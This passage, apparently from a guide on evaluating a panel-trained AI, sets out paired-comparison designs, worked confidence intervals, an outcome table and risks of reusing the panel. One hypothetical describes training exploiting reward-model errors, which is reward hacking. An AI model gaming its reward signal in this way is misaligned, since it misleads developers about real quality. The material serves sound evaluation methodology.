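5. Ask which response is better, or whether neither is, and whether each one is acceptable. The better of two responses may still be a bad one.
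6. Have both panellists and unseen evaluators judge pairs from the same pool, and report their results separately.
7. Check whether the result holds for pairs of similar length.
8. Compare people's choices with the reward model's predictions for the same pairs.

Evaluators can all have different prompts, because new responses are cheap to produce. Suppose each of the twelve panellists judges 40 pairs and each of 60 unseen evaluators judges 20. That takes 480 + 1,200 = 1,680 prompts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that nobody answers "neither":

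| Evaluators | Share of choices for the panel-trained AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve panellists | 66% | 62% to 70% |
| 60 unseen evaluators | 55% | 51% to 59% |

The panellists' interval covers only how these twelve people would judge responses to other prompts, while the outsiders' interval also allows for differences between people. The training has clearly moved the AI towards what the panellists want. Outsiders probably prefer its responses too, but only slightly.

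Suppose the reward model had predicted that the panellists would choose the panel-trained AI 90% of the time. The gap between that prediction and the actual 66% would be a direct sign that training had exploited the reward model's errors. If the reward model was also 76% accurate on stored pairs but only 58% on these new ones, the developers would know that it no longer worked well on the kind of response the AI now writes.

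Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Panellists prefer | Unseen evaluators prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-trained AI | Panel-trained AI | The AI learned something both groups value, which may only be clearer writing |
| Panel-trained AI | Baseline | The AI learned views that are particular to these panellists or that depend on having deliberated |
| Baseline | Panel-trained AI | Training made the responses more popular in general but moved them away from the panel's judgements |
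| Baseline | Baseline | Training made the responses worse, however accurate the reward model was |

### Repeated rounds with the same panel

Developers will usually want to use the results to improve the AI. They can add the panellists' new judgements to the training data, retrain the AI and ask the panel to compare its responses again. This helps because the reward model then learns from responses like those the AI now writes. Bakker and colleagues did two rounds of collecting ratings and retraining before their final evaluation.

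Each round also makes the panel less useful as a test. The developers keep the changes that these twelve people like, so the AI comes to suit their particular tastes. The panellists may learn to recognise the AI's style, after which the comparison is no longer blind. They may also get used to habits that would annoy a new reader.

Choosing between versions can also inflate the reported score, even if the panellists never change. Suppose the developers make ten versions of the AI, and the panellists would choose each one over the baseline 60% of the time. If the panellists judge 480 new pairs for each version, the scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 63%. If the developers release that version and report its score, they will overstate its performance by about three points on average, for the same reason that the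 highest-scoring response tends to be overrated.

Bakker and colleagues avoided reusing people by recruiting new ones for every session. An organisation that treats its panel as an authority can't do this, since it wants these particular people to correct the AI. It can still keep some prompts and people in reserve:

| Stage | Evaluators | Prompts | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each development round | The eight panellists at the first two tables | A new set each time | Retraining the AI and choosing between versions |
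| Final test | All twelve panellists and 60 newly recruited people | The 1,680 reserved prompts | Reporting how the finished AI performs |

The four panellists at the third table deliberated and supplied training judgements, but they don't see the trained AI's responses until the final test. If the other eight, who tested the AI repeatedly, like it much more than these four do, it may have adapted to them. Four people are too few to reveal a small difference. The 60 outsiders are easier to keep in reserve, because the developers can recruit them after the AI is finished, provided they set aside the money.

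The developers can use the reserve for only one final test. If they change the AI because of a disappointing final result, they need new prompts and new people before they can report how well the revised AI performs.
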